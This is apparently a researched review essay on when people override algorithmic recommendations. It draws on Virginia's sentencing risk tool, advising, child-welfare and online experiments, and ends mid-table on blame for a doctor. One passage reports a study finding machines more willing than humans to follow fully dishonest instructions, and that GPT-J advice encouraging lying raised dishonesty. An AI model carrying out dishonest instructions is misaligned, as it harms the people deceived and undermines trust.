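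The tool went into use statewide in July 2002. It covered people convicted of drug crimes, theft or fraud who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines would otherwise have recommended jail or prison. It gave points for age, gender, employment, marital status, the current offense and criminal record to predict whether they would be convicted of a new felony within three years. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the nine added for five or more previous terms in jail or prison.

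If a defendant scored below a cutoff, the front page of the judge's worksheet had a check in a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", just below the guideline sentence. The alternative was probation or, for someone facing prison, possibly a shorter term in jail. If the defendant scored above the cutoff, the box stayed empty and the guideline sentence stood. So the tool never recommended a harsh sentence, although the guidelines did.

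The checked box affected sentencing. Defendants just above the cutoff were similar to those just below it, but they were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Judges also seem to have treated an empty box as a warning. The tool did not change the overall incarceration rate, so any extra leniency toward people with a checked box must have been offset by extra harshness toward people without one.

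Judges denied the alternative punishment to 56% of the defendants for whom the tool recommended it, and granted it to 16% of the scored defendants for whom it did not. The bail judges in Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, mostly accepted lenient advice and often rejected harsh advice.

The contrast probably has two causes. A bail judge is dealing with someone who may be innocent, while a sentencing judge has to punish someone who is guilty. The sentencing judge may think that a low-risk thief still deserves jail. Harsh overrides were also easier to make, because a judge who ignored a checked box and imposed the guideline sentence did not have to give a written reason, while a judge who went below the guidelines without a checked box did.

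Some of the leniency attributed to judges may have come from prosecutors. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and the sentence was often negotiated by prosecutors, who could already see the risk score.

### Who received leniency

Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail or prison than older defendants with the same risk score and guideline sentence. The difference was about the same whether or not the tool recommended leniency. That is a large advantage among defendants not recommended for leniency, since only 16% of them got an alternative punishment.

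Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published version of the study also compares sentence lengths. The percentages below are converted from its estimates, which control for the risk score, the guideline sentence, the judge and a second risk score that the researchers built. The reasons in the last column are guesses at what a merciful judge might say, since nobody recorded the judges' motives.

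| Defendant | Difference in sentence length | Possible merciful reason |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter | Less to blame, and more easily damaged by prison |
| Female | 12% shorter | Children at home |
| Married | 8% shorter | A family that would suffer |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter | Poverty led to the crime |
| Black | 13% longer | None |

The first four rows fit the mercy hypothesis, but the last row suggests that judges didn't extend mercy evenly. According to the 2019 version, judges were also about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores when the tool had not recommended leniency. When the tool did recommend leniency, the racial difference was not significant.

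Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that racial gaps in sentencing grew across Virginia after the state introduced the tool, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. In the half of courts that seemed to respond most to the recommendation, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17% relative to white defendants'. They treat this increase as a warning sign rather than a general result because their measure of which judges responded was noisy and those judges may have been unusual in other ways.

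### Was it mercy or a better guess about risk?

Judges might have been lenient toward young defendants because they thought the tool exaggerated how much youth raises risk. If it did, a younger defendant would pose less risk than an older one with the same score, and a shorter sentence would correct for that error.

The second risk score helps answer this objection. Stevenson and Doleac trained it on more information, including each defendant's exact age, while Virginia's tool used only age brackets. If the tool had overstated young people's risk, their second scores would have been lower, and adjusting for those scores should have explained some of the leniency. It explained almost none, and the estimated difference stayed at about 23%.

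Comparing people with the same point total could exaggerate the effect of age on sentences. If a 22-year-old and a 45-year-old have the same total, the 22-year-old got 13 of his points for his age, and the 45-year-old got his in other ways, often through a longer criminal record. A judge who ignored age and punished people for their records would still give the younger man a shorter sentence. But controlling for the guideline sentence, which already reflects the offense and the record, reduced the estimated age difference only from about 25% to 24%.

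The remaining possibility is that judges underestimated the risk that young people posed. Stevenson and Doleac consider this unlikely, because courts have long been deliberately lenient toward the young. That seems right, but nobody asked these judges how risky they thought each defendant was. If researchers had recorded the judges' predictions as well as their sentences, they could have seen whether judges who gave young defendants probation also expected them not to reoffend.

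Judges also had good reason to doubt the tool because its predictions were weak. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it ranked the reoffender as higher risk only 58% of the time. The researchers' own model, which used a more flexible method and more data, reached 59%. This makes it hard to test whether judges knew more than the tool. In the 2019 version, an earlier second score did not predict which recommendations judges rejected, but a score that barely improves on the tool would probably not reveal whether judges had better information than the tool did.

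### Why youth counts in both directions

In *Breaking open the “black box”*, a post for a group that campaigns against mass incarceration, Sawyer (2018) asks readers to imagine sentencing a 19-year-old woman whose friends persuaded her to help steal a car. Her age makes her less blameworthy, because her brain is still developing and friends influence her more easily. But it also makes her more likely to commit another crime. If a risk tool labels her "high risk", the judge may not realize that the label partly reflects her youth, which the judge was about to treat as a reason for leniency.

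A risk score can't settle this conflict, because risk is only one of the things that matter in sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges may also weigh deterrence and retribution. Retribution depends on how much the defendant is to blame, which even a perfect prediction of his future crimes wouldn't measure. Youth is already a reason for leniency in American law. Every state has a separate justice system for children, and several have laws that call for milder treatment of young adults.

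Virginia could have left age out of its tool, but the tool would then have predicted less well, because age is one of the best predictors of crime. The state could also have kept age in the prediction and set a higher cutoff for young defendants. It would then have decided openly how much extra risk the public should accept for the sake of the young, instead of in effect leaving that decision to each judge.

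One objection to leniency is that a burglary does the same harm whether the burglar is 20 or 40. In Virginia, defendants just above the cutoff got harsher sentences and were 8 percentage points less likely than those just below it to face a new felony charge within three years. The exact figure is uncertain, but the data suggest that a judge who spares someone jail may be helping him while putting other people at greater risk of crime.

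Also, leniency toward the young may not always be an attempt to help. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves less punishment may give her a shorter sentence because it is fair, without feeling any sympathy. Another judge may think she deserves the same year in prison as an older woman, but spare her because prison would ruin her life. Only the second judge is clearly trying to help her, and Virginia's records don't show which reason a judge had.

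Poverty can also count either against a defendant or in their favor. In Skeem and colleagues' experiment, risk information made judges more likely to jail a poor defendant. In Virginia, judges were more lenient toward unemployed defendants than toward employed ones with the same score. These results are compatible, since a risk score can make judges harsher toward poor people overall while they still make some allowance for hardship.

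Stevenson and Doleac expect that judges are also reluctant to jail young people before trial, even though bail is supposed to depend only on risk. If so, researchers comparing bail judges with algorithms may have mistaken some leniency for bad prediction. The criticism is fair in general, but it can't fully explain why the mid-Atlantic city's judges performed poorly. Most of them did worse than the algorithm even when Angelova and colleagues compared defendants within the same age group, where leniency toward the young can matter much less.

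### What discretion did to sentences and crime

After the tool arrived, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew by about 12% on the same comparison. In simulations where judges always followed the tool, the gap in incarceration grew by 8 to 16 points, depending on what sentences the researchers assumed. Judges therefore prevented roughly half to three-quarters of that increase by using their discretion.

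The judges' departures from the tool's recommendations were much harsher on other defendants. If judges had given no jail time to anyone the tool recommended for leniency, incarceration among eligible defendants would have fallen by about 19 percentage points. In the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe a trade-off in which strict adherence would have meant less incarceration but longer sentences for young people. They call the judges' departures "suggestive of alternative objectives", which could include mercy, desert or anything else the tool did not measure.

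The tool was supposed to reduce crime by reserving cells for the riskiest people, but reoffending did not detectably fall. In the later estimates, new felony convictions within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points from a base of about 12%, with a standard error of 0.5 points. The true effect could plausibly range from a slight decrease to an increase of almost two points. Judges' leniency toward the young is probably part of the reason, since it made them reluctant to jail many of the people with the highest scores. The tool's poor accuracy probably also contributed.

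The tool's influence soon faded. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and was mostly indistinguishable from zero after that. The share of recommended defendants who received an alternative punishment also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the novelty and the effect of the training wore off, or that judges tried the tool and didn't find it useful. They cite a survey by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan in which one Virginia judge explained his lack of interest by comparing the tool to psychics.

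This decline would be surprising if judges had mainly wanted to help defendants. The checked box let them go below the guidelines without a written reason, so a merciful judge should have checked it more often as she became familiar with it.

Virginia also had a tool for sex offenders that could only recommend longer sentences, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% after it was introduced in 2001. Judges apparently became more lenient toward men with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac think a low score mainly protected judges from public anger if the man committed another crime, so the leniency may not have been mercy.

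### When helping is the job

College advising might seem like the best place to find overrides that benefit the affected person, because an adviser is simply supposed to help the student, while a judge has to balance the defendant's interests against everyone else's.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined a program at Georgia State University in which an algorithm flagged students at risk of doing badly. The university had randomly assigned 520 first-year students to specially trained advisers who could see the algorithm's predictions, and 517 to ordinary advising. After four years, the first group had a grade-point average 0.16 higher and about six more credits. Their graduation rate after six years was also higher. Georgia State was the only one of the eleven institutions in the trial where the program had significant positive effects, so its advisers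 may have been unusually good.

The advisers held 5,269 meetings with these students and recorded what they did in each one, choosing from a list of 20 actions such as correcting a student's schedule or sending the student to an instructor. They also wrote 1,888 comments. One student told an adviser that a medical condition made it hard to walk long distances, so the adviser found courses in nearby classrooms. Nothing in the university's administrative data would have suggested that schedule. The student later earned high grades.

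Schechtman and colleagues wanted to know how often advisers used such information well. They call an action "expertly targeted" if it meets three conditions:

1. It improves the student's outcome.
2. The adviser chose it because of something the algorithm could not see.
3. It helps this student more than it would help a similar student without that hidden circumstance.

They then proved that no analysis of recorded facts, actions and outcomes alone can show that all three conditions hold. Suppose students whose advisers sent them to career counseling later got better grades than similar students who weren't sent. The counseling might have worked, or the advisers might have sent the most motivated students. Worse grades would be just as ambiguous, because the advisers might have given extra help to students who were about to struggle, for example after noticing a family emergency.

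The researchers therefore used a weaker test, which checked whether an action was still correlated with a student's later grades or enrollment after accounting for the facts available to an algorithm. Five kinds of action passed, and the researchers estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly targeted using expertise. The true share could be much lower, because an action can pass this test without meeting the three conditions. The comments often mention money problems, personal circumstances or career goals, which supports the idea that advisers used what they learned.

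These results don't show how often advisers overrode the algorithm, because the original risk predictions were no longer available. They also can't distinguish kindness from private information as reasons for overriding. An adviser who wants a student to graduate has the same goal as the algorithm, so if she departs from its advice to help him, it's because she thinks she knows better how to help. But a judge can agree with the algorithm's whole assessment of a defendant and still reject its advice for the defendant's sake.

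In child-welfare work, it isn't obvious who the affected person is, because an investigation may protect a child and frighten an innocent parent. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers at a child-maltreatment hotline whose risk tool sometimes displayed a wrong score. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

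This is encouraging evidence that people with other information can catch an algorithm's errors, but only weak evidence that they override out of mercy. A worker who noticed that a score was too high and left a family alone helped that family, but she would also have been right to investigate a family whose score was too low. To find overrides made for the family's sake, researchers would have to look at cases where the score was correct.

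### When the decision-maker has something to gain

Judges and advisers usually gain nothing personally from harming the people they decide about. Experiments with money suggest that people protect others less when they gain from harming them.

In online experiments reported in *Algorithms as partners in crime* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), people who could correct a machine's decisions tended to take advantage of the bad ones instead of correcting them. When the roles were reversed and a machine could correct people's decisions, people decided much as they did when another human had that role. Krügel and colleagues conclude that it is safer to let the human decide and the machine correct.

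These experiments cast serious doubt on the idea that a human with the final say will protect the affected person. The supervisor only had to let an unethical decision stand, which probably feels less wrong than making it herself. A loan officer whose bonus depends on profit could be in the same position if an algorithm recommended overcharging customers who don't understand the terms.

Working with a machine doesn't necessarily make people selfish. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) used a version of the dictator game, in which one side decides how to divide money with someone who has no say. People made nearly the same choices whether they shared the decision with another person or with a machine. Whether the partner is human may matter less than whether the partner has already produced a selfish outcome that the person can simply accept.

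People can also use advice as an excuse. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023, *Corrupted by Algorithms?*) asked 1,817 people online to roll a die in private and report the result. The researchers paid one participant in ten, at 50 pence for each point reported. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports would average 3.5 across a large group.

Some participants first read short advice encouraging them to be honest or to lie, while another group received no advice. People wrote some of the advice, and the language model GPT-J generated the rest after training on examples written by people. Participants who got advice were told either its source or that it was equally likely to be from a human or an AI.

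| Advice (source not revealed) | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 21% |
| AI, encouraging honesty | 4.00 | 22% |
| Human, encouraging honesty | 3.92 | 19% |
| AI, encouraging lying | 4.59 | 32% |
| Human, encouraging lying | 4.58 | 39% |

Participants lied more when the advice encouraged lying, but advice to be honest had no detectable effect. Telling them that the advice came from an AI didn't change this.

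The share of sixes gives a rough idea of how many people told the biggest lie. If everyone who rolled a six reported it, the share of the others who falsely claimed one is

(share reporting a six − 1/6) / (5/6).

Even after the AI encouraged lying, only about 19% claimed a six they had not rolled, compared with about 5% with no advice, though others may have overstated their roll by less. But the stakes were tiny. With a one-in-ten chance of payment, the extra lying after the AI's advice was worth about three pence per person.

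Participants who had read advice to lie rated lying as more justifiable than those who had read honest advice did (41 versus 28 out of 100). They still held themselves mostly responsible for what they reported.

The advice to be honest did not measurably reduce lying, and someone who lies after reading it has rejected the advice for her own benefit. People may therefore reject an algorithm's advice when it is ethical but inconvenient, so we can't assume that they reject it mainly when it is unethical.

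The language model was primitive by current standards, but better writing might have made little difference, because participants already responded to its advice much as they did to human advice. AI systems that act for people pose a newer risk. A study in *Nature* found that machines were often more willing than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. This complicates Krügel and colleagues' proposal, because a machine that does whatever its user wants is unlikely to correct the user's bad decisions.

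A false report in Leib and colleagues' experiment cost the researchers a little money but harmed no particular person, so the experiment doesn't test whether people want to help others. Many people who would exaggerate a die roll might still refuse to take the same amount of money from a stranger they could identify.

### Separating kindness from everything else

None of these studies isolates the effect of helping another person when doing so has no downside for the decision-maker. Virginia's judges had to justify unusually lenient sentences and could face criticism for them. The advisers' job was to help, and the participants in the money experiments had something to gain. In the hiring experiments, when a recruiter must choose between two applicants, an override that helps one hurts the other.

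In a cleaner experiment, each participant would decide whether a stranger should receive a €5 bonus for a test the stranger had not yet taken. An algorithm would predict that the stranger will fail and recommend refusing the bonus, and the participant would know that the prediction is correct. The participant would be anonymous, would earn the same whatever she decided, and could override with one click. Overriding would give the stranger the €5 for some participants, while for others it would change only the computer's record and the stranger would get nothing either way.

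If people override more often when the stranger gets the money than when the stranger doesn't, the difference measures how much they want to help. The second group is needed because people often change recommendations for no good reason, as Sele and Chugunova's participants did, and a researcher without a comparison group could mistake this habit for kindness.

Researchers could then make the algorithm prejudiced for half of the participants in each group. This would help distinguish objecting to prejudice from wanting to help its victim, since overriding a prejudiced rejection does both in most experiments. When participants raised the scores of applicants with Turkish names, for example, they both corrected an unfair score and improved someone's chances of a job. But if the algorithm is prejudiced in someone's favor, and recommends the bonus for a woman only because she is a woman, overriding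 it would take €5 away from her. People who mainly object to prejudice should still override the recommendation, while people who mainly want to help should accept it.

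## Does it matter what an override costs the decision-maker?

Small differences in effort or scrutiny affect how often people override an algorithm. In one experiment, participants rejected fewer of an AI's suggestions when they had to type in the right number themselves. In another, freelancers followed an AI less when an evaluator could see how often they did so. Making overrides easier doesn't necessarily improve decisions, because the typing rule seems to have prevented at least as many mistaken corrections as useful ones.

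### What an override can cost

A decision-maker can pay for an override in several ways.

| Cost | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost pay | A banker ignores an AI that predicts repayment well, and earns less | The same pay whatever she decides |
| Time and effort | An annotator has to find and type the right number | Equal work for following and overriding |
| A written reason | An immigration official must explain why she rejected a recommendation | No reason for either choice, or an equally long one for both |
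| Approval | A child-welfare worker needs a supervisor to agree | Either choice takes effect at once |
| Image | A freelancer's evaluator sees how often she followed the AI | Nobody can connect the choice to her |

A deviation is cost-free if it costs the decision-maker nothing in any of these ways. In practice, a deviation can also count as cost-free if following the recommendation costs the same, because people compare the two. For example, overriding takes no extra work for a judge who has to write a paragraph whichever way she decides.

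Few experiments achieve this, partly because of how they pay participants. If researchers pay for accuracy and the algorithm is accurate, a typical override lowers the participant's expected earnings. If they pay a flat fee, as Wilson and colleagues did, following the algorithm is quicker.

Overriding a recommendation also takes more thought than accepting it, because a participant can accept it without forming her own view but needs an alternative to override it. Researchers can reduce this difference by asking all participants for their own answers before showing them the advice. It is harder to rule out the researchers' own influence, since participants know that someone will read their answers and may care what that person thinks.

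To test whether overriding a recommendation still burdens people, researchers could offer participants two envelopes, tell them truthfully that each contains €1, and have a computer recommend one at random. The choice doesn't affect what participants receive, so they should take the recommended envelope about half the time. If they take it 70% of the time, overriding is still a burden, even if only because of the trouble of choosing or the discomfort of saying no. Overriding in the main task would then be a burden too.

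### A penalty for departing from the advice

McLaughlin and Spiess model how penalties for overriding a recommendation affect decisions. They call a decision-maker's preferences "recommendation-dependent" if a recommendation changes how much she minds an outcome as well as what she believes. Departing from the recommendation then carries its own penalty.

In the simplest case, every override costs the same. Suppose a correct decision is worth 10 to a loan officer and a wrong one is worth 0. The algorithm recommends rejecting an applicant. After taking that into account, she still thinks there is a 60% chance that approving him is right. Approving is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average and rejecting is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she expects to gain 2 by overriding. If an override costs her 1, she approves the applicant. If it costs her 3, she rejects him, even though she thinks this is probably the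 wrong decision.

Write q for the probability she gives to the alternative and d for the penalty. She overrides if

10q − d > 10(1 − q), which means q > 0.5 + d/20.

In the main version of the model, she is penalized only if her override turns out to be wrong, so the same penalty deters her less. At 60% confidence, she expects to be penalized 40% of the time. A penalty of 3 then becomes an average penalty of 1.2, and she still overrides. Only a penalty above 5 would stop her.

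| Penalty | Confidence needed if every override costs this much | Confidence needed if only wrong overrides do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 52% |
| 3 | 65% | 57% |
| 5 | 75% | 60% |
| 12 | She never overrides | 69% |

A flat penalty of 12 for overriding makes the decision-maker follow advice she knows is wrong, because being right is worth only 10. A penalty for mistakes can't do this, because someone who is certain she is right doesn't expect to incur it. Paperwork is mostly a flat penalty, while malpractice suits and audits after a bad result are closer to a penalty for mistakes.

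People can feel a penalty for a wrong override even when nobody else imposes one. People tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and McLaughlin and Spiess show that this alone can produce a penalty if people compare each outcome with what the recommended action would have brought. If losses count double, a wrong override carries an extra penalty of 10 for the loan officer, and she needs to be 67% confident before she overrides. An experiment could therefore remove the pay, the paperwork and the onlookers and still leave a penalty in place. This result is theoretical, and they didn't measure how large the penalty is.

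Following the algorithm can also have a downside. If agreeing with it makes the loan officer look lazy, and avoiding that is worth 1 to her, then d is −1 and she overrides whenever she is more than 45% confident that the algorithm is wrong. When her confidence is between 45% and 50%, she rejects advice she thinks is probably right.

### Designing advice for people who pay to reject it

One implication of the model is that the best recommendation can differ from the decision the algorithm should make alone. In McLaughlin and Spiess's main example, a judge and an algorithm each have a different half of the evidence about a defendant. Suppose a mistaken release is three times as bad as an unnecessary detention. If the algorithm decided alone, it should detain anyone whose risk, on its half of the evidence, is above 25%. As an adviser, it should recommend detention only above 50%, because the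 judge will apply her own caution afterward and learns most from advice that splits the cases evenly.

Suppose the judge also fears the consequences of mistakenly releasing someone against the algorithm's advice. She will follow recommendations to detain too often, so the algorithm should make fewer of them by raising its threshold above 50%. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this holds more generally when the penalty is small, except in unusual cases.

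They also suggest letting the algorithm return "don't know". If the judge faces no penalty after that output, she can use her private information freely in the cases where the algorithm is least informative. A designer can always set up such a tool so that decisions are at least as good, on average, as those of the judge alone or the algorithm alone. This isn't guaranteed if the tool must always recommend one option or the other, because when the penalty for overriding is large and the algorithm has little information, any recommendation can lead to worse decisions than the judge would make without one.

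Some tools show only a risk score, which people may read as a recommendation. The designer of such a tool could hide middling scores. Hiding them removes information, so it would harm a judge who feels no penalty for departing from a score. An institution would need to know how reluctant its staff are to depart from scores to tell whether hiding some would help.

These remedies assume that the decision-maker and the institution want the same thing. When they don't, a penalty for overrides may improve decisions. A prejudiced recruiter who is penalized for rejecting fair recommendations will act on her prejudice less often. But the same penalty would discourage a fair-minded recruiter from rejecting a biased recommendation.

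### Having to supply the right answer

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of effort directly in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, imitating the kinds of mistakes that language models make. Participants marked each of ten figures as correct or incorrect. Some, chosen at random, also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

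These participants rejected fewer figures, missed more of the AI's errors and made fewer false corrections. In the raw comparison, they judged 68% of the figures correctly, against 66% for participants who only had to click. Accuracy did not differ between the two groups in a regression that controlled for age, time spent and other characteristics.

Beck and colleagues stress the missed errors, and they are right that the extra work discouraged people from correcting the AI. But a rule that reduces rejections leaves accuracy unchanged only if half of the rejections it prevents would have been wrong, and raises accuracy only if more than half would have been. The participants who could reject with one click therefore gained no accuracy from their extra corrections. Even the raw difference was only two percentage points, which over the seven figures that counted toward accuracy is about one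 more correct judgment for every seven people.

Effort may be only part of the explanation. Participants had to find the right figure before they could enter it, so anyone who suspected an error but saw no better figure in the table had a reason to reconsider. The rule may have worked partly by making people check their objections, which would explain why it prevented false corrections as well as useful ones. False corrections were common. For example, 79% of participants rejected a correct figure that depended on a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

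The experiment also offered some participants a £0.75 bonus if their accuracy was in the top 10%, but the bonus had no consistent effect. This is weak evidence that pay doesn't matter, because an average participant could expect to earn only about 7.5 pence from the bonus. Paying people specifically to follow the advice did have an effect in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' small follow-up.

No one's loan or freedom depended on these figures. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave the same way if rejecting an AI's credit recommendation required extra documentation, but they do not answer the question.

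### Having to give reasons or ask permission

Some institutions make rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. The UK Home Office, which runs the immigration system, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases that recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that the tool's training materials mention recommendations about deportation, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, through which EU citizens can apply to stay in Britain after Brexit. Officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it.

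Privacy International fears that officials with demanding targets and a backlog of cases will approve whatever the tool recommends. For example, if accepting a recommendation took two minutes and rejecting it took ten, an official with 30 cases could finish in an hour by accepting them all, but rejecting ten would add 80 minutes.

The group also objects that officials have more time to reverse their rejection of a recommendation than their acceptance of one. It is less clear how this rule affects their choices. It gives others more time to talk an official out of a rejection, but she may also be more willing to reject if she knows she can take it back. For migrants, the main danger is that officials have less time to undo a mistaken acceptance.

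This account rests on documents that the Home Office disclosed, which include no figures on how often officials reject recommendations. It therefore shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly officials respond to it. A decision notice from the ICO, the regulator that handles complaints about freedom of information, reproduces a request for other details that would help. The requester asked what information caseworkers receive with each recommendation, and whether the Home Office reviews all recommendations or only a random sample. The information caseworkers receive affects how hard it is to override a recommendation, because an official who doesn't know why the tool picked someone will struggle to explain why it was wrong.

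American courts have had similar rules. Virginia's judges had to justify unusual leniency in writing, and Kentucky's had to give a brief reason for overriding a recommendation. But neither state varied its requirement while keeping everything else the same, so no one can tell from their records how many overrides the paperwork prevented.

Needing permission should deter people more than having to write a reason, because a supervisor can refuse. Yet this requirement did not stop the hotline workers in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study from rejecting wrong scores. They may have been willing to ask because they had good reasons. The study doesn't show how many other overrides they decided against because they needed permission.

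### Looking as if you need the help

Concern about how others see them can make people override more. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork to categorize images. After giving an answer, a worker saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. The job paid $10, and an evaluator's ratings would be used to choose the 30% of workers offered the job again for $20. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their final accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

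When the evaluator could see this, workers switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They turned down more recommendations without getting better at choosing which ones to accept.

The workers had little obvious reason to do this. They knew the evaluator had been told to consider only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. Telling them that the evaluator also knew about their strong record on the platform made no difference. Almog then let workers choose which of their qualities to highlight in public feedback. They were more than twice as likely to choose confidence in their own judgment if the feedback would also reveal their use of AI. They seem to have feared that agreeing with an AI would make them look unsure of their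 own judgment.

The workers were right to worry. When Almog rehired some of them to rate other workers, the raters gave lower ratings to those who relied more on AI. Following three more recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did, even though the raters' own pay depended on choosing someone accurate.

A better reputation could lead to better-paid work on Upwork. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, removed this incentive in an experiment with 220 people. Participants categorized 50 blurred images and could win $5 if one randomly chosen answer was right. Everyone then joined a video call of one or two minutes to learn the result. Half knew beforehand that the caller would also compare their use of the AI with the average, but the caller's opinion could not affect their pay.

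When the AI's answer differed from their own, participants who expected an ordinary call kept their own answer 21% of the time. Those who expected a review of their AI use kept it about 28% of the time. Across all rounds, those expecting a review adopted the AI's recommendation 4.5 percentage points less often and were 2.7 points less accurate, which is about six fewer correct answers for every ten recommendations they gave up. The effect came mainly from non-white participants, but Almog did not plan this comparison as a main test, and each ethnic group was small.

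In both experiments, following the advice looked bad. A judge whose released defendant commits a crime, however, may be worse off for having ignored it. Making decisions more visible could therefore raise or lower the number of overrides, depending on what the audience disapproves of.

### Do free overrides bring correction or noise?

In the model, removing a cost adds the overrides it used to prevent, which are the ones people are least sure about. With a flat penalty of 3, these are the cases in which the loan officer is between 50% and 65% confident that the advice is wrong. If her confidence is accurate and spread evenly over that range, 57.5% of the added overrides will be right, so a hundred of them would fix 57.5 mistakes and create 42.5, for a net gain of 15 correct decisions. But if she is overconfident by 15 percentage points, only 42.5% will be right, and a hundred overrides would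 mean a net loss of 15 correct decisions.

People often seem to be at least that overconfident when they know nothing the algorithm doesn't. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' study, keeping one's own prediction took no extra work, and only about 36% of the overrides were right. In Almog's online experiment, participants who expected an ordinary call had no form to fill in and no reason to think anyone would discuss their use of the AI. They still rejected about a fifth of the recommendations that differed from their own answers, although they knew the AI was right 85% of the time. Their own first answers were right only 47% of the time. These overrides reduced their chance of winning the bonus, so they would presumably have rejected more with nothing to lose.

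Overrides should do more good when people have information the algorithm lacks, and a form that discourages a hotline worker from rejecting a wrong score could leave a child in danger. But most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study used such information badly. Making overrides easy is likely to help where people both know more than the algorithm and use that knowledge well, but will probably just add noise to decisions elsewhere.

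Overrides made out of mercy also shouldn't be judged by their accuracy. When overriding costs a judge nothing, a slight wish to help the person or a slight dislike of them is enough to change the decision, so the override reveals little about how strong the motive was. Researchers could measure that strength by charging participants to override in the €5 bonus experiment proposed earlier. If some paid nothing, others 10 cents and others €1, the fall in overrides as the price rose would show how much participants would give up to help.

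## Are people blamed less when they follow an algorithm?

When a patient is harmed, mock jurors usually judge the doctor more harshly for rejecting an AI's advice than for following it. But following the advice protects the doctor little compared with having no AI. In experiments about a judge whose decision led to a death, an algorithm's support did not reduce the blame on the judge.

### Less blame than whom?

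Suppose an AI marks a brain scan as clear, a radiologist agrees, and both miss a bleed. Observers might blame her less than a radiologist who missed the bleed after the AI flagged it, one who worked without an AI, or one who relied on a colleague's opinion. The first comparison matters most for overrides, because once she has the advice she can only follow or reject it. The second shows whether having the algorithm reduces her blame, and the third shows whether algorithms differ from other advisers.

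Researchers also measure different reactions. Blame is the judgment that someone is at fault. Punishment is a penalty for that fault, such as a fine. Legal liability is a court's finding that someone is legally responsible for the harm, which in a malpractice case depends largely on whether the doctor acted as a reasonable doctor would. Felt responsibility is the decision-maker's own view of her part in the outcome, so a radiologist may feel responsible for a death for years after a jury has cleared her.

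"Responsibility" covers several judgments. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of bail advice, measured eight notions of it separately, including whether an adviser had the authority to prevent further offenses, whether its decision led to a new crime, and whether it should justify its advice.

### A judge who frees a drunk driver

Legal scholars and ethicists have worried that officials can use algorithms to avoid blame. An official who followed a bad recommendation could blame the algorithm, while one who rejected a good recommendation would have no excuse. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested this by having Americans read about a judge sentencing a repeat drunk driver. In every version, the judge granted probation and the man later killed a pedestrian in another drunk-driving crash.

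Only the advice to the judge varied. Some participants read that the judge received none. The others read that an algorithm, a probation officer, or both had made a recommendation. The recommendation was either probation, which the judge followed, or prison, which the judge overrode.

The first study pooled two representative samples, about 2,800 people, who rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10. Compared with a judge who had no advice, blame was higher by 9% of the scale when the judge followed the algorithm and by 6% when the judge overrode it. These increases did not differ significantly from each other, or from the increases when the advice came from a probation officer. Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result.

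The effects were small, between 0.16 and 0.28 standard deviations, and the advice did not change how likely people were to vote for the judge. In a second study, with 1,423 people, the effects were in the same direction but not significant. These results do not establish that following an algorithm backfires, but studies of this size should have detected a benefit if it protected judges much.

How much people blame a judge for overriding an algorithm may depend on how much they trust experts. In the second study, people who trusted experts most blamed the judge who overrode the algorithm about 33% more than people who trusted experts least did. Only a minority had enough trust in experts to blame that judge more than a judge who received no advice.

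Some participants seem to have thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had failed to do the job. Ozer and colleagues estimate that this belief accounts for about two-thirds of the effect of following the advice. The estimate is fragile because that effect was not significant in the second study. Participants also gave their views on the judge's role after reading about the death, so those who already blamed the judge may have been more likely to say that the judge should have thought harder.

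### Mock jurors and a chemotherapy dose

Doctors seem to gain more from following advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to judge a doctor who consulted an AI about chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times larger. The doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the patient was always harmed. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

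| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

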